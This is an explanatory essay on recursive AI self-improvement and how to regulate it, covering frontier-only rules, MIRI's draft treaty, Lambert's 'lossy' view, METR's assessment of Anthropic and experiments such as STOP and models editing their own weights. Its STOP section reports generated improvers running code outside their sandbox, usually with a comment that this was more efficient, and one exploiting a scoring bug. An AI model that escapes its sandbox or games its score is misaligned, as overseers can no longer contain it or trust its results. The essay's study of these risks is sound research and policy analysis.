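Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the main reply in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that a crude version of any new algorithm will come before the efficient one, and that the crude version will first become useful on a massive amount of compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

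Greenblatt doesn't accept that a simple core means fast progress. He says the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers still needed many years to get this far. Programs for chess and Go also took years to move through the range of human skill. He estimates from the training record of a later Go system that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

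Byrnes answers that crude versions will exist but won't impress anybody. He says the algorithm will do nothing that language models can't already do until it is almost complete, so there will be no long period when it is useful but still weak. Another commenter argues that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which must have been useful, so partial copies of the brain should be useful too. Someone else replies that a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

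Greenblatt's account fits the history of AI better. Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to programming software, but a year later Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its model research and development. An algorithm that needs much less compute could still exist, and capable AI researchers might even find it sooner.

If Greenblatt is right, the new algorithm will first appear at a company that frontier-only rules cover, and regulators will have somewhat more than a year to react before it runs on cheap hardware. After that, rules that still covered only the largest companies would have the gap that Byrnes describes.

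### Limits on research itself

Byrnes thinks the dangerous work is researchers trying out small models and publishing the results, and he considers regulating this so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading and courts found them unconstitutional. He proposes working instead on making brain-like AI safe before anyone knows how to build it.

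MIRI has drafted a treaty to do what Byrnes thinks is hopeless. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both training and research, and a joint technical body would monitor compliance. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10²³ FLOP, and any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI describes that as about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster.

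The table shows how long various training runs would take on the largest cluster that could stay outside those facilities, assuming each chip runs at 35% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 weeks | MIRI's draft: monitoring begins |
| 2 × 10²² | 6 weeks | Byrnes's upper limit for a human-level system |
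| 10²³ | 7 months | MIRI's draft: limit on further training of an existing model |
| 10²⁴ | 6 years | MIRI's draft: limit on all new training |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 23 years | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 10²⁵ | 57 years | California AB 1 |
| 10²⁶ | 570 years | California SB 53 |

A university-sized cluster could hardly reproduce DeepSeek-R1, let alone a model above California's thresholds. But it could retrain a downloaded model for months without reaching MIRI's limit, or run a new trial every three weeks that stays below the monitoring threshold. The compute limits would be even less effective against Byrnes's scenario. Its ten H100s fall below the threshold of sixteen, and an algorithm only twice as efficient as his upper limit implies would escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if an approach that needs far less compute succeeded.

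For that reason the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many sites. The technical body could monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. It would remain legal to use existing models and to use AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis.

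Enforcement would depend more on monitoring people than on monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research the treaty would forbid, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. But if AI agents can do the research, the number of skilled people is no longer a good guide to who can carry it out. The estimate therefore holds only if the treaty comes into force before such agents are widely available.

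Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the alternatives fail. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

### Spreading self-improvement on purpose

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, opposes slowing down recursive self-improvement. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he says he would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". For those who do want to slow it, he suggests barring the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using that model to work on frontier AI, while giving everyone else access to it. Howard says that the frontier then, by definition, doesn't advance, and that no dangerous imbalance of power develops.

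The definition doesn't settle the matter, because the second-ranked laboratory could use the best model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and put that laboratory in the lead. Still, the rule would keep a leader from extending its lead by using its best model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project's option of automating research only with older models has a similar purpose, but Howard would let the leader's rivals use the newest model.

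Howard's position makes most sense if the main danger is that one company gains too much power. Wide access doesn't help a group keep control of its own system. It also gives attackers better tools, so it reduces misuse only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

### Bans that apply to everyone

A legislature could also ban recursive self-improvement itself, whoever carries it out. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, announced plans for such a bill in September 2026, after talks with MIRI and other nonprofits. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction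 Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

Stan's account, which draws on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, mentions no exemption for small developers. Enforcement would be narrower, with the new agency focusing on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors working inside every frontier laboratory. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders is more explicit about whom it binds. His office says "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent AI, though this bill bans a kind of system rather than a way of improving one, as Khanna's does.

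A few students who let an agent rewrite its own scaffold on a rented server might well break Khanna's ban, depending on how the bill defines self-improvement. With the auditors at the frontier laboratories, probably no one would notice.

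## The view that self-improvement is limited at every scale

The students' agent may be harmless even if nobody inspects it, because its improvements may run out. On the third view of self-improvement, the same is true of the largest developers' systems. AI systems help build better AI systems, but friction weakens each round of improvement, whether the developer has eight chips or a million. If so, no amount of compute would be enough for a runaway loop, and the question of how much it needs is secondary.

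### Lambert's three sources of loss

The main statement of this view is *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He lists three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models keep producing better models, each improvement is bigger than the last, and nothing along the way makes the loop less efficient. He expects models to become central to AI development but thinks friction will break all three assumptions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

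He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is weak support for a limit, since technology advanced a great deal after 1900.

Lambert's first reason is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are already good at lowering a model's test loss, which is its error in predicting text it hasn't seen, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product, Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and an agent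 that raises one score at a time doesn't learn to do that.

Judging ideas is also hard for current systems. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had scored for soundness. The twelve leading models tested all rated the proposals too highly.

The second source of loss is that extra agents increasingly repeat one another's work. Salvaggio suggests this happens because the agents are copies of the same model, with the same training, and so tend to converge on the same ideas. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this limit to the usual theory of an intelligence explosion. Whether growth takes off then depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel. As the title suggests, such a limit may only delay an explosion.

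This second reason weakens arguments that rely on the size of the largest developers, because the more Lambert is right about repetition, the less a large stock of chips helps, at least for running agents. A company with a million agents has 12,500 times as many as a group with 80. The company gets about 112 times as much done if research output grows with the square root of the number of agents, but only about 11 times as much if it grows with the fourth root.

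His third reason is that compute is scarce even in a rich company. Teams compete for it, so a good idea may have to wait for chips or for a manager's approval. Cheaper compute would only partly help. A reader commenting on Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, predicts that people would respond by running more agents, and that the delay would move to whoever designs the experiments and interprets the results, because that judgment can't be parallelized.

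Another reader objects that "lossy" is the wrong word, because Lambert mostly describes bottlenecks. A company can remove a bottleneck by buying chips, changing how it allocates them or automating the judgment that slows everything down. The limit would be much harder to escape if every improvement in one ability damaged another, but Lambert offers less evidence of such tradeoffs.

### Feedback, collapse and compute

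Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers reaches a similar conclusion. Bounded self-refinement, where a system improves itself against a fixed test, works well and is already common in industry. In open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes its own standard of what counts as better, the survey finds limits in every respect that current evidence can measure.

One limit on self-improvement is the need for outside feedback. Chen and colleagues rank types of feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom, and find that self-improvement is stronger when the feedback is more reliable. Programs that search for better algorithms do well because a computer can score every candidate. Agents that write whole research papers do much worse because nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a paper is important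 or even sound.

Without outside feedback, loops tend to collapse, and they can do so in several ways:

- A model trained again and again on its own output loses the rarer cases, much as a photocopy of a photocopy loses detail.
- When one model sets exercises for another, it may settle on a narrow band of problems that earn it a reward.
- A model that judges its own work may approve errors because it has the same blind spots as a judge that it had as an author.

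These results apply to completely closed loops, which developers can avoid by mixing in real data or running programs to see whether they work. Both bring in outside information, but nobody has established how much is enough. The survey also describes a system that detected its internal score rising without any gain on the outside target and changed its search in response.

Compute is the remaining limit, but the economic estimates cited in the survey differ on whether it would stop a loop that improves only software.

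The survey covers only published research, so it cannot show what happens inside the largest companies. The number of papers about "recursive" systems cannot show this either. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines 114 studies that ran an improvement loop. In 90 of them, the researchers call their loop recursive self-improvement, although nearly all such work is bounded.

Chen and colleagues concede that none of the theoretical limits applies to bounded self-improvement in which people choose the direction. The leading developers now work in roughly this way.

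### The company as the "self"

Salvaggio compares a fully closed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. A system's abilities depend on where one draws its boundary. At Anthropic, the "self" that improves is the whole company, including the staff who choose the problems and notice when an approach has failed, and the machines that run the tests. Without these people and machines, the model has no obvious way to keep improving.

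Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build and run the experiments but were poor at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognizing when to start again. Two questions are a small sample, but these failures are what we would expect if Lambert's first reason is correct.

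Salvaggio's objection works well against the idea of a lone program that rewrites itself into a superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about loss of control. Employees who approve changes they no longer understand are not really in charge, even though they are still part of the process. A small group also does not have to run a closed loop, because it can replace its base model whenever a larger developer releases a better one and so gain improvements that its own agents cannot find.

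### Levelling off or rising more slowly

A self-improvement loop that weakens may stop, or it may continue more slowly than people feared. Lambert's linear forecast implies a gain ratio of about one, if every round takes the same time. Linear progress would eventually reach any given level of ability, but it would leave more time to prepare than exponential growth would.

A ratio below one implies a ceiling, but the ceiling may be high and progress toward it may be fast. Suppose the first round takes six months and adds 10 points, and each later round adds 90% as much as the one before but takes only 80% as long. The total gain can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 points, but progress per month increases with each round because the rounds shorten faster than their gains shrink. The first ten rounds add 65 points in about 27 months, compared with 39 months at the original pace.

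The theory therefore doesn't imply that self-improvement will level off before it becomes dangerous, and Lambert doesn't claim that it will. He expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years and thinks AI research has a very high ceiling. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough at finding software vulnerabilities, whether or not the progress that produced it was linear.

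### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct challenge to this view comes from measurements at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

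Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
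|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times no surprise |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The estimate of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It may also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

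METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team found no bottleneck to progress. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although employees described "signs of life".

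Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part most relevant to Lambert's argument. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

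In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. But in a confidential version of the report, it said a speedup of more than two was plausible, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

### How much of Lambert's view survives

A doubling of speed is hard to reconcile with the view that AI assistance hardly matters, but it is quite consistent with most of the speedup in people's work being lost before it reaches the models. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a twelvefold speedup in staff's work only doubled the speed of model progress.

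Cotra (2026) gives reasons for such a gap in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from both better software and more training compute, so software progress must speed up by perhaps two to three times to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the required labor speedup to ten times.

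On this account, AI must keep making researchers faster just to maintain the new pace of progress. Lambert would expect it to fall short, while Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. One year of progress at double speed doesn't show which of them is right, because a one-time increase to a higher steady rate would produce the same result.

The writer nostalgebraist thinks this happened. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes that the writer still adds to, points to a similar doubling at OpenAI in 2024, when the company began large-scale training of models to reason step by step. Progress there was roughly linear before and after the change. Anthropic may have had the same one-time speedup a year later. Mowshowitz responds to a related claim, that Anthropic's record shows a single jump in ability. He points out that including the company's unreleased models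 raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models make a single jump less likely, but a lasting change to a faster linear rate could still explain them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute, and that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting research compute as well, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. That would weaken the case for a loop that runs on AI labor alone, but it would also make compute a major factor.

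METR's findings count against the claim that self-improvement has already stopped being effective at the largest companies. But they come from one of the developers with the most chips, so they don't show that a group with one server could double its own pace.

### What the view implies for rules

If self-improvement always levels off before it becomes dangerous, legislators don't need special rules on it for any developer. A ban such as Khanna's would mainly burden ordinary engineering, and a frontier-only rule would be just as unnecessary. Laws on models' capabilities, for instance in computer security, would still matter.

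If progress only rises more slowly, the view supports waiting and measuring, with stricter rules ready in case the measurements change. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that a large acceleration could add to the danger well before AI does all the research. A rule that applied only after that point could come too late.

Anthropic's safety policy already has such a threshold. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10,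 Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

To apply such a test, regulators would need data on unreleased models, which METR saw only because Anthropic agreed to share it. They would also need a way to show that a training loop is not improving itself beyond a set limit. Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical work on how a company or anyone else could do this.

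## How capable a model must be to start improving itself

The case for frontier-only rules assumes that a self-improvement loop needs a model that can do leading AI research. If a much weaker model is enough, anyone who can download one can start a loop. Several groups of researchers have tried such loops on models of different strengths. The weakest models fail and often get worse, but open-weight models already have the ability that separates success from failure in these experiments.

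### Why a weak model makes itself worse

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to its own code, of which 20 would help and 80 would do harm, each by one point. Keeping them all would cost it 60 points, so it tests each change first. If the tests give the right verdict 90% of the time, the agent keeps 18 good changes and 8 bad ones and gains 10 points. If they are right only 60% of the time, it keeps 12 good changes and 32 bad ones and loses 20 points. In general:

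net gain = number of changes × (p + a − 1)

Here p is the share of proposed changes that would help, and a is the share of verdicts on those changes that are correct. The loop starts only if p + a is greater than one. A weak model proposes worse changes, which lowers p, and if it also has to judge them, a is lower too. The actual requirement is probably stricter, because a single bad change can stop a program from running, and few good changes have as large an effect.

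However, a person or automatic tests can judge the changes for the model. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the results and throw out bad rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Automatic tests can now do much of that work. In *Self-Harness* (2026), fixed models edited their own scaffolds, and the system kept only edits that passed tests for lost performance. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. By the formula above, even an agent whose ideas are good only 5% of the time gains 4 points per 100 changes if the tests are right 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking them to try can make their answers worse.

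A model also seems to need more ability when it has to run more of the improvement process itself. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes an experiment in which Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process as it went along. This approach beat processes with stages fixed in advance when the model was strong, but did worse than them when the model was of medium strength.

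Running more copies of a weak model helps little. The same paper tested 30 agents from one model family on 55 programming tasks. Most of the agents failed on 23 tasks, and every round included at least one task that none of them solved. Picking the best of many answers lets a group reach its best member's level sooner but not exceed it.

### Starting a loop and sustaining it

A model that can make one useful change to itself has started a loop. Whether the loop goes anywhere depends on its gain ratio, here written q. If q stays the same, the total after n rounds is:

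total = first gain × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)

The table shows what this means for a first gain of 10 points.

| Gain ratio q | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | None |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | None |

After one round, all four loops look the same. After two, a gain of 7 points may still be hard to distinguish from a gain of 10 on a noisy benchmark. An experiment that reports a single successful round therefore shows that a model can start a loop, but provides almost no information about q.

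In real systems q changes from round to round. It falls as the easy improvements run out, and it rises if the system gets better at finding or testing improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes testing for the second effect by checking whether the new version achieves a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. By that standard, a system counts as recursively self-improving only if it passes this test over several generations.

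### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of strong and weak models in such a loop. STOP starts with a short human-written program called the seed improver, which takes a program to improve, a function that scores programs, and access to a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best.

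To apply this to the improver itself, Zelikman and colleagues needed a score for improvers. They used the average quality of the programs an improver produces, which they call its meta-utility:

û(I) = average over all tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

In this formula I is the improver, L the language model, s the starting program for a task and u the function that scores it. The loop then runs as follows:

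1. The seed improver I₀ receives its own code as the program to improve and û as the scoring function, and returns a new improver, I₁.
2. I₁ receives its own code and returns I₂.
3. The process repeats for a number of rounds chosen in advance.

The language model stays the same throughout, so only the scaffold improves.

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule labels each ten-bit string by whether certain positions hold an odd number of ones, but a few of the labels are wrong. A program has to work out the rule from labeled examples and then label new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, although scores in individual runs sometimes fell.

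After four rounds, one of the better improvers also beat the seed improver on five tasks that were not used to develop it. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, and from 59% to 74% on a puzzle about dividing a network in two. On a harder problem about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

GPT-4 came up with most of the standard methods of automated search. Some of its improvers kept a list of the best versions so far and worked on each of them. Others combined pairs of old versions into new ones, improved a program one function at a time, or occasionally accepted a worse version to avoid getting stuck. The first method resembles Tree of Thoughts, which was published well after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. None of the methods was new to computer science, and STOP's researchers did not think its scaffolds were better than those that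 experts build by hand.

The same loop failed with weaker models. Zelikman and colleagues ran it 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only three runs (12%) gained at least 3%. Average performance fell. It fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open-weight model, because most of Mixtral's edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

Most of GPT-3.5's ideas were reasonable, but it failed because the code it wrote was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies was to replace random bits of text in a program, with a small chance of a change on each line. That does little damage to a short puzzle solution but wrecks a longer program such as the improver. In other runs, most of the new improvers were so bad that an improver that returned its input unchanged scored best, and after that no further improvement was possible.

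Skill at the task did not predict skill at self-improvement. GPT-3.5 scored 65% with the seed improver and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time.

Zelikman and colleagues thought it unlikely that STOP would work consistently with any open model then available. Strong open-weight models now far exceed the March 2023 version of GPT-4 used in that work, so if the minimum for this kind of loop lay between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, openly available models now meet it. Later agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite much more of their own code than STOP did.

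### Models that edit their own weights

A newer experiment, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), let four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 edit their own weights rather than their scaffold. Each model received a set of its own graded answers to math problems, usually 256. It could write code to read and change its weights, look at its internal activity, and compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The researchers blocked ordinary training, so every new value had to come from code that the model wrote.

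| Model size | What happened | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 90% of its code runs failed, and it never tested itself | No edit |
| 4 billion | The edited version solved nothing in any of 17 tests, but the model kept adding edits until the end | Edits withdrawn |
| 9 billion | It tested edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could reveal a loss | 47.5% to 0% |
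| 27 billion, first session | Its edit helped on ten chosen problems but not on a broader set | Edit withdrawn |
| 27 billion, second session | It kept an edit that three tests in a row had favored | 57.2% to 58.3% |

The 2-billion-parameter model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The two mid-sized models mostly added random noise to their weights. The largest model measured how its internal activity differed between answers that finished and answers that ran on too long, then edited its weights along that difference. It also abandoned edits that tests showed to be harmful, which the 9-billion-parameter model did not. In terms of the formula above, the largest model had better ideas and made better use of the test verdicts.

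Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with the largest model, adding an automatic check on problems that the model could not see. Every session started from the original weights. In five of them the model withdrew or found nothing worth keeping. The other three produced separate edits that raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, though the first gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy only rises over the eight sessions, which happened because each edit replaced a weaker one. In a self-improvement loop, each session would have to build on the previous session's edit, so the experiment provides no estimate of q.

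The gain of 6.6 points came largely from fixing a fault. The original model often reached the right answer but kept generating text, in one case repeating a sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit. The best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in 48 layers, and fewer answers hit the limit. This fault can only be fixed once, so a second round would have to find a different improvement.

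The evidence for a minimum size is also weaker than it appears in the table. Each of the smaller models had only one complete session on its own weights, and under the same conditions the largest model withdrew its edit. The largest model succeeded when the researchers limited each answer to about 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000, which left time for more tests. They did not test the smaller models under this easier condition. The automatic check would have caught the edit that ruined the 9-billion-parameter model, but it could not have supplied a better edit.

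A second task partly answers the objection that the smaller models may have had nothing to fix, because it gave each model a fault that could be repaired. The researchers damaged a copy of each model by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy. The largest model found the damaged matrix and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The copies of the other three models stayed at zero.

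If the minimum model size for this kind of editing is between 9 and 27 billion parameters, it is very low by current standards. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

### Producing answers and checking them

Many loops that retrain a model depend on the model being better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. The model writes many answers, judges them, and trains on those it judges good. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the generation-verification gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the answers a model approves and all the answers it writes. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 50% of those that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. Training on the approved answers can raise the model's accuracy by roughly that much, but if the two figures are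 equal, the model's judgment adds nothing.

The researchers also used a relative version, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. In the example the model could still gain 60 points, so the relative gap is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. (The actual measure does this for each question and takes the average.)

The smallest models Song and colleagues tested on math problems, with half a billion parameters, had no gap under nearly every method of checking, although they got some answers right. The same was true of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Above that level, the relative gap grew with training compute when the model explained its reasoning before giving a score. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If so, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, with no sudden jump once a model is past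 the minimum.

The minimum depends on the task. On small Sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters could improve. One of them solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the answers it approved were correct. Models from the same family with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, even though checking a Sudoku takes only a few simple rules. On trivia questions, no model of any size improved noticeably, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either.

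A small group can use one model to write answers and another to check them. When Song and colleagues kept the writing model fixed and changed the checking model, the gap grew with the checker's ability. Someone who can rent a strong model as a checker could therefore start a self-improvement loop with a weaker model writing the answers. If a program can check the answers, neither model's judgment matters much.

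Greater size helped models start improving themselves but not keep improving. Song and colleagues repeated the loop with models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for all of them. The models' answers also became less varied. After more rounds, the models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, perhaps because the check removed rare but correct answers.

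*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes self-improvement with a simple model in which the gap between a language model's skill at checking answers and its skill at solving problems drives improvement. Skill at solving grows faster than skill at checking, so the gap closes and improvement stops. A larger initial gap leads to a better final result but does not prevent the process from stopping.

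These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier that evaluated their own outputs without external checks, so self-improvement loops that run code to check their results may last longer.

### From a useful loop to a dangerous one

These experiments all concern useful self-improvement on puzzles, mathematics and ordinary agent work, where a gain of a few points is not dangerous. No one has measured how capable a model must be to start a self-improvement loop that leads to a loss of control or a decisive lead.

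The nearest thing to such a measurement comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the research. The condition for lasting acceleration is:

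direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If improvements get harder to find, so that the direct effect is only 0.4, the route through AI capability must contribute more than 0.6.

Using Epoch AI's capability index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own speed, so it could easily be wrong by enough to matter. It also measures the gain from the next point of capability, not a level of capability that a regulator could write into law.

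There may be no such level. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares a loop to an epidemic, which grows if each case causes more than one new case. The corresponding number for AI research is:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a more capable AI could speed up research (no longer the share of correct verdicts), χ is the fraction of that help that reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If rounds take equal time and outside resources stay fixed, R works much like the gain ratio. A laboratory that quickly tests and adopts AI-written improvements could have an R above one with a weaker model than a slower laboratory would need. R can also fall below one again as progress gets harder, so a loop may accelerate for a while and then slow down.

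In the simplest version of the model, more money and compute speed up research without changing whether R is above one. That would weaken the case for frontier-only rules, although Burtsev notes that limited capacity for experiments could lower χ.

Groups that share their work can keep improving even if each would level off alone. If two groups each have an R of 0.6 and each gains a further 0.5 from the other's improvements, together they reach an R of 1.1. Many small groups that publish their code could in principle do this, though Burtsev has no measurements showing whether they do.

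Some dangerous behavior appears well below any of these thresholds. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 new versions of the seed improver, which ran programs inside a sandbox that restricted what their code could do. In 42 cases the new version appeared to run code outside the sandbox, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. GPT-3.5 did so in 12 cases. An explicit warning did not lower either rate. Another improver exploited an error in the scoring function and scored more than 1,000% accuracy.

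A loop that levels off can also reach a harmful ability first, such as skill at breaking into computers. If the first gain is g points and the distance from the starting model to that ability is d, the loop gets past that point when:

q > 1 − g ÷ d

If the first round of self-improvement gains 10 points and each later round gains q times as much as the one before, q has to be above 0.8 to reach a dangerous ability 50 points away. If the ability is 20 points away, q has to be above 0.5, and if it is less than 10 points away, one round is enough. Each better open-weight model shortens the distance, so a loop that levels off harmlessly today could later reach a dangerous ability without any advance in self-improvement methods.

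## How far agents that rewrite their own code have improved

The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote one short program. Since 2025, researchers have let whole coding agents rewrite their own tools, instructions and working methods. They usually measure progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. People have checked that each problem is solvable. An agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Another benchmark, Polyglot, has exercises in several programming languages. Most of the exercises require writing a new program in a single file.

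The best-known of these agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. Most later systems started with higher scores on that benchmark and gained less. There is little evidence that any of them became better at improving itself.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines* (2003), which rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test and borrowed from Darwin the idea of keeping many variants.

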